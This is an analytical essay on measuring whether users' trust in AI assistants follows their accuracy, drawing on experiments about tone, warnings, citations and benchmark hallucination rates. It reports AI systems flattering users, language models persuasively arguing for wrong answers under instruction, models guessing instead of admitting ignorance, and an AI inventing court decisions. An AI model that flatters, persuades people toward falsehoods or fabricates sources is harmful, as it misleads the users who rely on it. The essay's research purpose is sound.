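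All eight models became less sycophantic when instructed to prioritise accuracy, but seven also withheld deserved support more often. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still caused the same problem in two of four models.

A fall in goodwill ratings is difficult to interpret after an assistant has been changed to flatter users less. Users may miss the flattery, or the assistant may now be refusing reassurance they deserve. To separate these explanations, a researcher can have people who don't know which version they are reading judge whether the user in each conversation deserved support, and then compare ratings from conversations where the user did with ratings from those where the user did not.

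Warning labels can also change how users rate a flattering assistant without changing its effect on them, as the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* states. A lower trust rating is therefore weak evidence that a label has protected anyone.

### Calling an assistant a companion

People's opinions of assistants also depend on what others tell them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The first study had 470 participants.

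People who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that language models can think, have intentions and feel emotions. But they trusted the models' outputs less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). So people who see an assistant as more like a person don't necessarily trust its answers more. The study measured trust with a single question about outputs, so people may still have thought that a companion cared more about them. Separate scores for competence and goodwill would have shown whether they did.

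Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 other people, who then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

| Video | Final answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, but the machine video made people more careful about answers that contradicted themselves. They accepted 57 percent of these, compared with 62 percent for all participants. People apparently noticed contradictions more easily than errors, since they accepted more of Theta's wrong answers (80 percent) than of its right ones (71 percent). The questions had surprising answers, so a wrong answer often agreed with what people already believed.

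Trust may still affect reliance. The first study found the difference in trust and the second measured reliance, so nobody can check whether the people who trusted the outputs more also accepted more answers. The difference in trust was also less than half a point on a seven-point scale, too small to expect a large change in behaviour.

### The same answers in two tones

A simple experiment can show how much wording affects ratings and reliance. The researcher writes 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong, each in a plain and a warm version. Half of the users see only the plain versions and half see only the warm ones. Accuracy is 50 percent in both groups, so it can't explain any difference between them.

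The rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, are a good starting point for writing warmer versions of answers. They require a model to use caring language and acknowledge the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail, adding little text and avoiding emojis. The researcher still needs to check the results, because a reassuring phrase can weaken a warning. Someone who doesn't know what the researcher is testing could list the claims in each version, and the researcher could then rewrite any pair whose lists differ.

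Here is an invented result for questions with two possible answers:

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Character | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Goodwill | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Composure | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 30% | 20% |
| Questions users got right | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Three of the ratings went up although the assistant was no more accurate, so ratings can't replace a measure of accuracy. The warm tone also led each user to accept one more wrong answer and one more right answer. These effects cancel out at 50 percent accuracy. If 16 of the 20 answers had been right and users had reacted in the same way, users of the warm versions would have got 14.4 questions right on average, compared with 13.2 for the plain versions. With only 4 right answers, they would have got 9.6 right instead of 10.8. A warm tone that increases acceptance equally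 for all answers therefore helps users if more than half of the assistant's answers are right and harms them if fewer than half are.

The same design works for hedges, with the addition of a third group that sees hedges mainly on answers in which the model had low confidence. If these hedges accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, overreliance should fall in this group with little or no rise in underreliance. Competence ratings might also fall, which would tempt a company that judged the assistant by its ratings to remove hedges that had helped its users.

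In this example, detecting the change in ratings takes more participants than detecting the change in behaviour. If users' true tendency to accept wrong advice has a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point rise in overreliance. For the same chance of detecting a 0.3-point rise in competence ratings, each group would need about 175 people if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

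## Testing whether trust follows accuracy

A warmer tone can raise an assistant's ratings without making it more accurate. An assistant can also become more accurate, or less, without much change in users' ratings or behaviour. Researchers can test for this in three ways, and the results may disagree:

- *Between assistants*: do users rate the more accurate of two assistants higher and follow it more often?
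- *Between answers*: do users accept more of an assistant's right answers than of its wrong ones?
- *Over time*: do ratings and reliance move towards the assistant's accuracy as users gain experience?

### Assistants A and B again

Suppose users of the two invented assistants from the discussion of overreliance also rated competence on the 1999 scale, where totals run from 6 to 42.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
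|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Average competence score | 36 | 35 |
| All advice accepted | 80% | 78% |
| Right answers accepted | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 75% |

Accuracy differs by 30 points, but the competence scores differ by one point and acceptance by two. In Lee and See's terms, these users' trust has poor resolution. If 100 people rated each assistant and the scores have a standard deviation of 6, the margin of error around the one-point difference is about 1.7 points, so the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 3 points.

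A researcher can also measure how far users misjudge each assistant's accuracy by asking how many of 100 answers they think were right. If they say 85 for A and 82 for B, they underestimate A by 5 points and overestimate B by 22.

Users do slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept A's right answers 11 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, and B's 5 points more often. But A gave only ten wrong answers, so one or two unusually obvious mistakes could account for much of A's 11-point difference. The researcher would need more questions to fix this, because additional users would all see the same ten mistakes.

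The ability to tell answers apart can also make users seem to trust the more accurate assistant. If users accept a share *a* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, then

total acceptance = w + (a − w) × accuracy

Suppose users treat both assistants alike, accepting 80.7 percent of right answers and 74 percent of wrong ones. The formula gives a total of 80 percent for A and 78 percent for B, as in the table. So the two-point difference is no evidence that users trust A more. They may trust both assistants equally and accept fewer of B's answers only because B makes more mistakes and they reject a few of the mistakes they notice. To find out whether users trust A more, a researcher can have both assistants give identical answers to a final set of questions and compare how many of each assistant's answers users accept.

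The test over time needs several measurements of trust, for example after every 25 questions. People may trust any assistant more as they get used to it, so the test must include both assistants and check whether trust in A and trust in B diverge.

Even a perfectly rational user would gain and lose trust at different speeds. Suppose she starts out thinking an assistant is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate, like A, or 60 percent accurate, like B. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90 percent by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. After three right answers and one wrong one, the odds are 0.84 to 1, slightly below the even odds she started with. A sharp fall in trust after an error therefore isn't necessarily an overreaction.

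### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

All of this assumes that users learn which answers were right. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right.

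Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most groups the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, however accurate it had been before. If groups gave in at different rates then, the likely reason is what they had learned from the first four conversations.

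The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | People | Told the right answers? | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
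| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Jones and colleagues often describe these results as trust, but they measured reliance. With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but without it, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on reliance.

The second experiment alone would be weak evidence for this, because nearly everyone accepted every adviser's advice, which left the percentages little room to differ. The third is more convincing because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and acceptance without feedback was near the middle of the range. Among people without feedback, acceptance was 10 points higher for the adviser that had always been wrong than for the one that had always been right. The margin of error is about 20 points, so a good record might still have raised acceptance, but it is unlikely to have done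 so by more than about 10 points, compared with 46 points among people who received feedback.

### Why the paper reports both 21 and 61 percent

After the adviser gave four wrong answers in a row, with feedback each time, 61 percent of people in the first experiment still ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question, but only 21 percent did in the third. The figures differ because the researchers chose the fifth question in different ways.

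In the first experiment, the question was one the participant had been very unsure about (average confidence 21 percent), and the adviser argued for the right answer in about half of the cases. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (average 95 percent), so the adviser was always wrong.

People who are unsure may change their answers whatever the adviser tells them. Jones and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person with confidence *c*, written as a fraction, would switch by chance with probability

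(1 − c) / 2

A person with no confidence would then switch half the time, and a completely certain person never would. The formula gives about 40 percent for the first experiment and 3 percent for the third. The adviser that was always wrong did about 21 points better than chance in the first experiment and 18 points better in the third, although the second figure could be due to chance. So the two results are much closer than they look. The formula is only an assumption, however, because no group answered the questions twice without advice.

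The 61 percent is still surprising, because when a question has two options, a user can always get the right answer from an adviser that is always wrong by picking the other option. Some people may have done this when the adviser was easier to ignore. In the third experiment, other students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, and after four wrong hints with feedback, 6 percent followed the fifth.

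### Low ratings, high reliance

After the first experiment, people rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation, an item Jones and colleagues label "reliable". The adviser that had always been wrong scored 2.5 out of 7, and the one that had always been right scored 4.1. Yet 61 percent had just followed the always-wrong adviser on the last question.

The two results can be reconciled. The 2.5 is an average over everybody, and the people who followed the adviser may have rated it higher than the others did. The item is also about a real situation, where people might be more careful than in an unpaid quiz. And after the fifth conversation, people learned whether they had been right, so those the adviser had just misled again had another reason to rate it low.

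Ratings also followed accuracy better than behaviour did in the second experiment. Without feedback, people estimated that the adviser with a perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three about equally. Reliance may therefore not follow accuracy even when ratings do, so both need testing.

People had more trouble judging why an adviser was wrong. For the adviser that was always wrong, their average rating was 5.7 for the likelihood that it had made honest errors and 5.9 for the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The second explanation was correct, since the model could usually have given the right answer. A listener who hears only the bad advice cannot tell which of Aristotle's causes produced it, ignorance or bad character. An assistant that makes many mistakes may therefore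 lose points for character as well as competence, even if it is not dishonest.

### Rejecting the answer but not the adviser

Without feedback, people did fairly well on the test between answers but failed the test between assistants. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, they adopted 81 percent of its right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones. They often noticed that an argument was bad, but in the fifth conversation they were no less willing to listen to the adviser that had made it. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

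The explanations apparently helped people notice the errors. Students who saw only a one-line hint adopted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Their own knowledge also mattered. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a right answer was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a wrong one when people were 50 percent confident in their original answer, and about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90 percent confident. Most people consult an assistant about things they don't know, so this advantage is likely to be small in those cases.

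Feedback does not solve this problem. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had been right four times had good reason to trust it, so they accepted 96 percent of its wrong answers in the fifth conversation. The three tests can therefore give opposite results for the same users, and running only one of them is not enough to call users well or badly calibrated in general.

### Does trust start high and fall?

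Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is more easily lost than gained. In their fourth experiment, 83 percent of people adopted the AI adviser's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before they knew anything about its accuracy. After four right answers, 90 percent did, but the difference could be due to chance.

But this comparison favours the first conversation, because the adviser was right in about 80 percent of those early disagreements and in only half of the final ones, and right answers were somewhat easier to accept. When the researchers compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, acceptance rose from 74 to 90 percent.

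The third experiment also suggests that people can gain trust. After four conversations in which the adviser was always right, 67 percent of people who received feedback followed its advice on the last question, compared with 38 percent of those who received none. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, and with about 50 people in each, a 29-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. The adviser was wrong on the last question, so accurate feedback about its earlier answers made people worse off. With an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, the same increase in trust would usually help them.

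### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, people agreed with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported what the participant already thought. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, about 71 percent adopted the AI's answer and 48 percent adopted the human's.

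The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they defended a correct answer, 35 percent of their conversations contained false statements, such as the claim that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall. The result therefore shows that people follow a fluent model more than a stranger who knows little about the topic.

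People noticed when these human advisers were right, but rated them only slightly more reliable for it (4.3 out of 7 for advisers who had always been right, and 3.8 for those who had been right half the time). The AI's ratings for the same records were 5.4 and 4.0. The humans may have gained less because their explanations were so poor that being right looked like luck. Competence ratings may therefore depend on both whether an answer is right and how well the adviser explains it.

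### How far the results reach

The experiments suit the question unusually well, but they differ from everyday use. The first three used students at a single American university. In all four, people found the questions very hard, earned nothing for correct answers, and had all five conversations in one sitting. Jones and colleagues gave every group in the fourth experiment feedback, so the finding that people can't judge an adviser without feedback comes only from students.

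The models were also instructed to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary assistant isn't trying to win an argument, and may back down when a user objects to its mistake. GPT-4.5 occasionally backed down despite its instructions, but GPT-5 never did. Across all four experiments, the models backed down in 11 percent of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer against someone who disagreed.

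The differences in accuracy were also very large. No popular assistant is wrong every time, and even the fourth experiment compared an adviser that was always right with one that was right half the time. If students without feedback could not tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong, they would probably not notice the difference between A and B. It's unclear whether feedback would help as much with A and B, because both are usually right and users would need more than four answers to tell them apart.

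### What people use instead of accuracy

Without feedback, users have to judge an assistant by signs that may be unrelated to its accuracy. A researcher can test whether users rely on one of these signs by varying it independently of accuracy, so that it appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues separated consistency from accuracy by making right and wrong answers from their fictional assistant, Theta, equally likely to contain a contradiction. People agreed with 85 percent of the consistent answers and 62 percent of the contradictory ones, but they were no more likely to agree with right answers than with wrong ones.

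This would often be sensible outside the laboratory. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and that a tenth of the right answers and two fifths of the wrong ones contain contradictions. Then 8 of the 16 contradictory answers are wrong (50 percent), compared with 12 of the 84 consistent ones (14 percent). A user who checks only the contradictory answers will use her time well, but she will miss 12 of the 20 errors.

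People may also judge an answer by its citations. Biswas and Lin cite experiments in which citations increased trust even when the sources gave weak support, though they also cite evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers. A made-up source looks as credible as a real one until somebody looks for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case that Biswas and Lin mention, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and the court punished the lawyers.

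Evidence from real conversations is less clear. In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, users were *more* likely to question answers that contained a web address. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.73 times as high for these answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.86 times as high. This doesn't show that links make people suspicious, because assistants may give links mainly on topics that users already doubt, or users may find it easier to dispute an answer once they have read its source.

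The share of answers in these chats that appealed to research, experts or other authorities was probably lower than the 31.9 percent that a word search flagged. In a small sample that the researchers reviewed, only about two thirds of the flagged answers made such an appeal, which would lower the share to about 21 percent, not counting any that the search missed.

An experiment on citations would need right and wrong answers, each with and without a source. The sources for the wrong answers should be real documents that don't support the claim, so that users can discover the error by reading them. If citations raise acceptance equally for right and wrong answers, people are responding to the presence of a source without reading it, whereas an increase only for right answers would mean they are reading the sources.

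### Attitudes and warnings

Users also have existing opinions about AI. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chat in which a fictional assistant called ChatAI gave advice on sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same factually correct text, but half first read a warning that the assistant's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. All participants then rated the assistant's expertise, integrity and benevolence on 14 pairs of adjectives, much like McCroskey's.

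The warning did not significantly change the ratings. It lowered them by at most about a third of a standard deviation, and the best estimate is less than half of that. Many participants may have skimmed past it, since 55 percent failed a question about whether they had received such information. But the results were much the same when the researchers excluded those people.

Attitudes towards chatbots predicted the ratings far better than the warning did. After allowing for the other measures in the study, attitudes accounted for about 23 percent of the remaining variance, and the warning for half a percent. Everyone had read the same text, so differences in accuracy cannot explain these results. But the researchers asked about attitudes after people had read the chat, so some people may have said they liked chatbots because this one had impressed them.

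The advice was correct, so participants who ignored the warning were no worse off, and ignoring it doesn't show that they were gullible. A useful warning would lower trust in wrong answers without changing trust in correct ones, which a general notice at the top of a chat can hardly do. A fairer test would include wrong answers and count how many people accept them with and without the warning.

In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same advice, attributed to either ChatAI or a human scientist. They rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and ChatAI 5.11, although the advice was equally accurate. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that people followed AI more than humans, but that study compared AI with a stranger rather than a professor. People may trust an assistant more than an amateur and less than an expert, which would be reasonable in most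 fields.

### Getting the accuracy right

All of these tests require measuring the assistant's accuracy correctly, which is difficult. Taking the figure from a published benchmark is risky, as current benchmarks show.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. At its launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalised models for guessing instead of admitting that they didn't know (Artificial Analysis, 2025). At the time, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Leading models have since become much better.

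They still differ greatly in how often they guess. The company calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 69 percent, although that model had the highest share of right answers in the same results. A model can therefore be very knowledgeable and still guess often when it lacks the answer.

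A rate of 69 percent does not mean that 69 percent of a model's answers are wrong. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out roughly what happens to 100 questions put to Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly answered or not attempted | 10 | 36 |
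| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but when Gemini 4 Carbon gives a definite answer, it is right more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Either model could be called more accurate, so a researcher testing whether users trust the better assistant has to decide in advance how to count "I don't know". For a study of overreliance, the natural choice is to measure the accuracy of the definite answers, because those are the only ones users can accept.

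Accuracy also changes from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Someone who formed an opinion of OpenAI's models in the summer and answered a survey in the autumn would have been judging a model that guessed far more often than the one then on sale. The test itself changed in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from before and after are not comparable.

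The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and then, later the same day, 2 percent. The same model had a rate of 51 percent on AA-Omniscience. These rates measure different things, and none of them is the chance that the model will get a user's tax deduction wrong.

The safest approach is to grade the answers that participants see. For A and B, that means grading 100 answers from each. The margin of error is about 6 points for A and 10 for B, which is small enough when the true difference is 30 points. If the assistants were right 90 and 85 percent of the time, the researcher would need about 680 answers from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both answered the same questions. The report should also give each assistant's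 exact model version and settings, and the dates of the study.

### Comparing named assistants

A survey could test whether the public trusts the most accurate of the well-known assistants most. People would rate ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on McCroskey's competence scale, and a researcher would compare the average ratings with measured accuracy. The main difficulty is that this gives only four data points, however many people take part. To be statistically significant, the correlation between ratings and accuracy has to exceed .95 with four assistants, or .63 with ten.

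People also choose which assistant to use. Those who didn't trust Gemini may have stopped using it, so its remaining users would rate it highly whether or not it is accurate. A user's rating also depends on the questions she asks. If programmers prefer one assistant and students another, the ratings will partly reflect how well the first handles code and the second handles essays.

Records of real conversations, such as those Biswas and Lin studied, avoid some of these problems but don't include a measure of accuracy. In a better design, each participant would ask two assistants the same 20 questions, with the assistants' names hidden from half of the participants, and the researcher would grade all the answers. If people rate the more accurate assistant higher only when the names are hidden, reputation is keeping trust from following accuracy.

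### What helps users judge accuracy

The best-supported method is to tell people promptly which answers were right. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, this feedback changed a 10-point preference for the wrong adviser, which may have been chance, into a 46-point preference for the right one. But people rarely get such feedback in ordinary life. The man who copied the wrong limit into his tax return may hear from the tax office a year later, if at all, and by then he may not remember where he got the figure.

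Other remedies have a mixed record. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Knowing the subject may not help much. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder for the AI advisers to persuade in those fields. People who enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that enjoyment. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that hedges can help if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

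Users can also get feedback by asking an assistant questions they already know the answers to. Suppose a tax adviser tries an assistant on 20 such questions and decides to trust it if it gets at least 16 right. An assistant like A, which is right 90 percent of the time, will pass about 96 percent of the time. One like B, which is right 60 percent of the time, will pass about 5 percent of the time. Twenty questions are enough to tell the two apart. The four questions used in the experiments would often not be enough, since B would get all four right about one time in eight.

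Such a test works only if the questions resemble those the user will ask later. An assistant may do well on the standard deductions that every tax adviser knows but badly on the unusual cases an adviser needs help with. The adviser also has to repeat the test when the company releases a new version.

A researcher can build the same idea into a study. Only half of the users would see the right answer after each of 20 practice questions. All users would then rate the assistant and answer a final block of questions without feedback, in which A and B give the same mixture of right and wrong answers. If feedback works, users who practised with A should rate it higher and follow it more in the final block than users who practised with B. In that block, the researcher should still count right and wrong answers separately, because users who have learned that A is usually right may check its answers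 less.
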